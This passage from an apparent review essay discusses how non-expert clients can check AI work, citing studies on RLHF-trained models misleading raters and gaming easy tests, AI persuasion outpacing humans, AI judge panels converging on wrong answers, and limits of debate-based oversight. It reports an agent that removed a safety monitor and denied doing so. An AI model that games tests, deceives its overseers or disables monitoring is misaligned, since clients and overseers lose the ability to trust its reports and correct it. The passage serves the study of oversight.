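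People approved more of the models' work after the models were trained, although the work was hardly any more correct. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

These rates show how little an approval can be worth. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right and that people approve every right one. If they also approve a share f of the wrong ones, the chance that an approved answer is right is

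1 ÷ (1 + f)

This is 71% when f is 0.41 and 61% when f is 0.65. Without any check it would be 50%.

The programming raters were students who could run the code. They wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem. The researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate what such raters would notice. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests, failed harder ones and were more difficult to read.

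Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs caused much of this. The training software cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't have worked out the answer, so it could learn little except how to sound right. When they corrected this in one of the experiments, the model became more accurate and stopped exploiting its reward. Wen's team replied that such cuts are common and that real raters don't have time to read long documents either.

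The critics didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, where the cuts were less severe. It is doubtful that ordinary training produces misleading models as readily as Wen and colleagues concluded, but their evidence on the raters is stronger. Raters with some skill, ten minutes and a bonus for being right accepted many programs that didn't work, and the owner would have less skill and probably no more time.

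### Judging by the AI's own explanation

A client who can't check the work itself may ask the AI to explain it, and then judge the explanation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give a reason to be wary of this. In their first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The humans competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion further than every group of them:

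| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Debaters coached using the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, against an AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 |

In a fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised donations by 21p and talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by 7p.

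The last row of the table suggests that the AI's advantage came from making many claims quickly. It normally replied at once with almost 300 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People who had heard more falsehoods were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up, and false claims left them feeling just as well informed as true ones.

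The owner's sense that an explanation is convincing, or that she has learned a lot from it, is therefore poor evidence that the plan is sound. A long explanation also contains more claims than she could check. She would do better to ask for the two or three facts the plan depends on most and confirm them elsewhere. A shorter explanation is less persuasive, but the experiments give no evidence that it is more accurate.

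The comparison is limited because Hackenburg and colleagues told their AIs to persuade, while most AIs that explain a plan have no such instruction. Policy proposals also have no answer key, so the experiments measured how far people's opinions moved, not how often they ended up wrong. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This small difference fits the expectation that clients will catch fewer mistakes outside their own field.

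The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This does little to help an owner who reads the explanation and approves the plan the same afternoon, but it is a reason to delay decisions that aren't urgent.

### If the specialist may be misleading the client

Requirements research offers little help with an AI that wants to mislead, because researchers usually assume that the analyst doesn't want to. The analysts in these studies skip questions, forget half of what they hear and reuse work from their last project, but they have no reason to hide a need they have found. The faults in the inspection experiments were also accidental. Readers can learn where people tend to make mistakes, but someone hiding a fault can put it where readers don't look. Kaindl and Ferdigg conceded something similar about malevolent systems.

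One can reply that validation never depended on trusting the supplier. Clients insist on acceptance tests partly because suppliers have their own interests, and independent reviewers, tests and outcome data can expose a bad product whatever its maker intended. The evidence partly supports this reply, and the support differs for each kind of check.

Extra reviewers help if they miss different things. If each review finds a share d of the faults, and the reviews are independent, then n reviews together find

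1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If each reviewer independently found 38% of the faults, the professionals' best rate, two reviews would find 62% and three would find 76%. Real reviews together find fewer than this because some faults are hard for everyone. If the reviewers are copies of one AI model, the second and third reviews may add almost nothing.

Copies of one model can also mislead each other. Carro and colleagues gave panels of seven AI judges different starting beliefs and let them confer. When all seven were copies of one model, outvoted judges switched to the majority's answer 17% of the time if they had been right and 9% of the time if they had been wrong. In panels of different models, the figures were 11% and 28%. An owner who wants a second opinion should therefore get it from a different company's model or from a person, and should not show the reviewer the first AI's explanation.

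A test doesn't depend on anyone's honesty while it runs, but it covers only the cases someone thought to include. An AI that can predict the tests can satisfy them without doing the job, as the programs trained on two easy tests did. Tests are a better safeguard if someone else writes them and the AI never sees them. They should also examine the system itself, not just the AI's account of it. When OpenAI's agent denied removing a safety monitor, its user could have learned the truth by inspecting the program but not by asking the agent.

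Checking outcomes takes the least expertise. The owner can count how many patients turned up without knowing anything about software, and if she sends reminders to a randomly chosen half of them, she can see whether the reminders improve attendance. In the Indian trial of phone reminders, only the patient data showed that the system had no effect. But such data arrive late and cover only what someone measures. If a relative reads a diagnosis on a patient's phone, the patient may leave the clinic without saying why, and the attendance figures would look no worse.

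No experiment described here tested all three safeguards against an AI that was trying to mislead its client over a long piece of work. The closest evidence comes from two experiments in which a lone adviser argued for a wrong answer half of the time. People questioning the adviser got 78% right when software had verified its quotations, and 49% when they had only the adviser's word. The experiments used different questions and models, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the quotations, but it is what one would expect if a client needs some evidence that the adviser can't fake.

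Stronger systems may also be harder to check by any method. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of four games between AI systems, including one about hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in skill, the weaker overseer had its best chance of success in debate, but in every game it succeeded less often as the system it supervised grew stronger.
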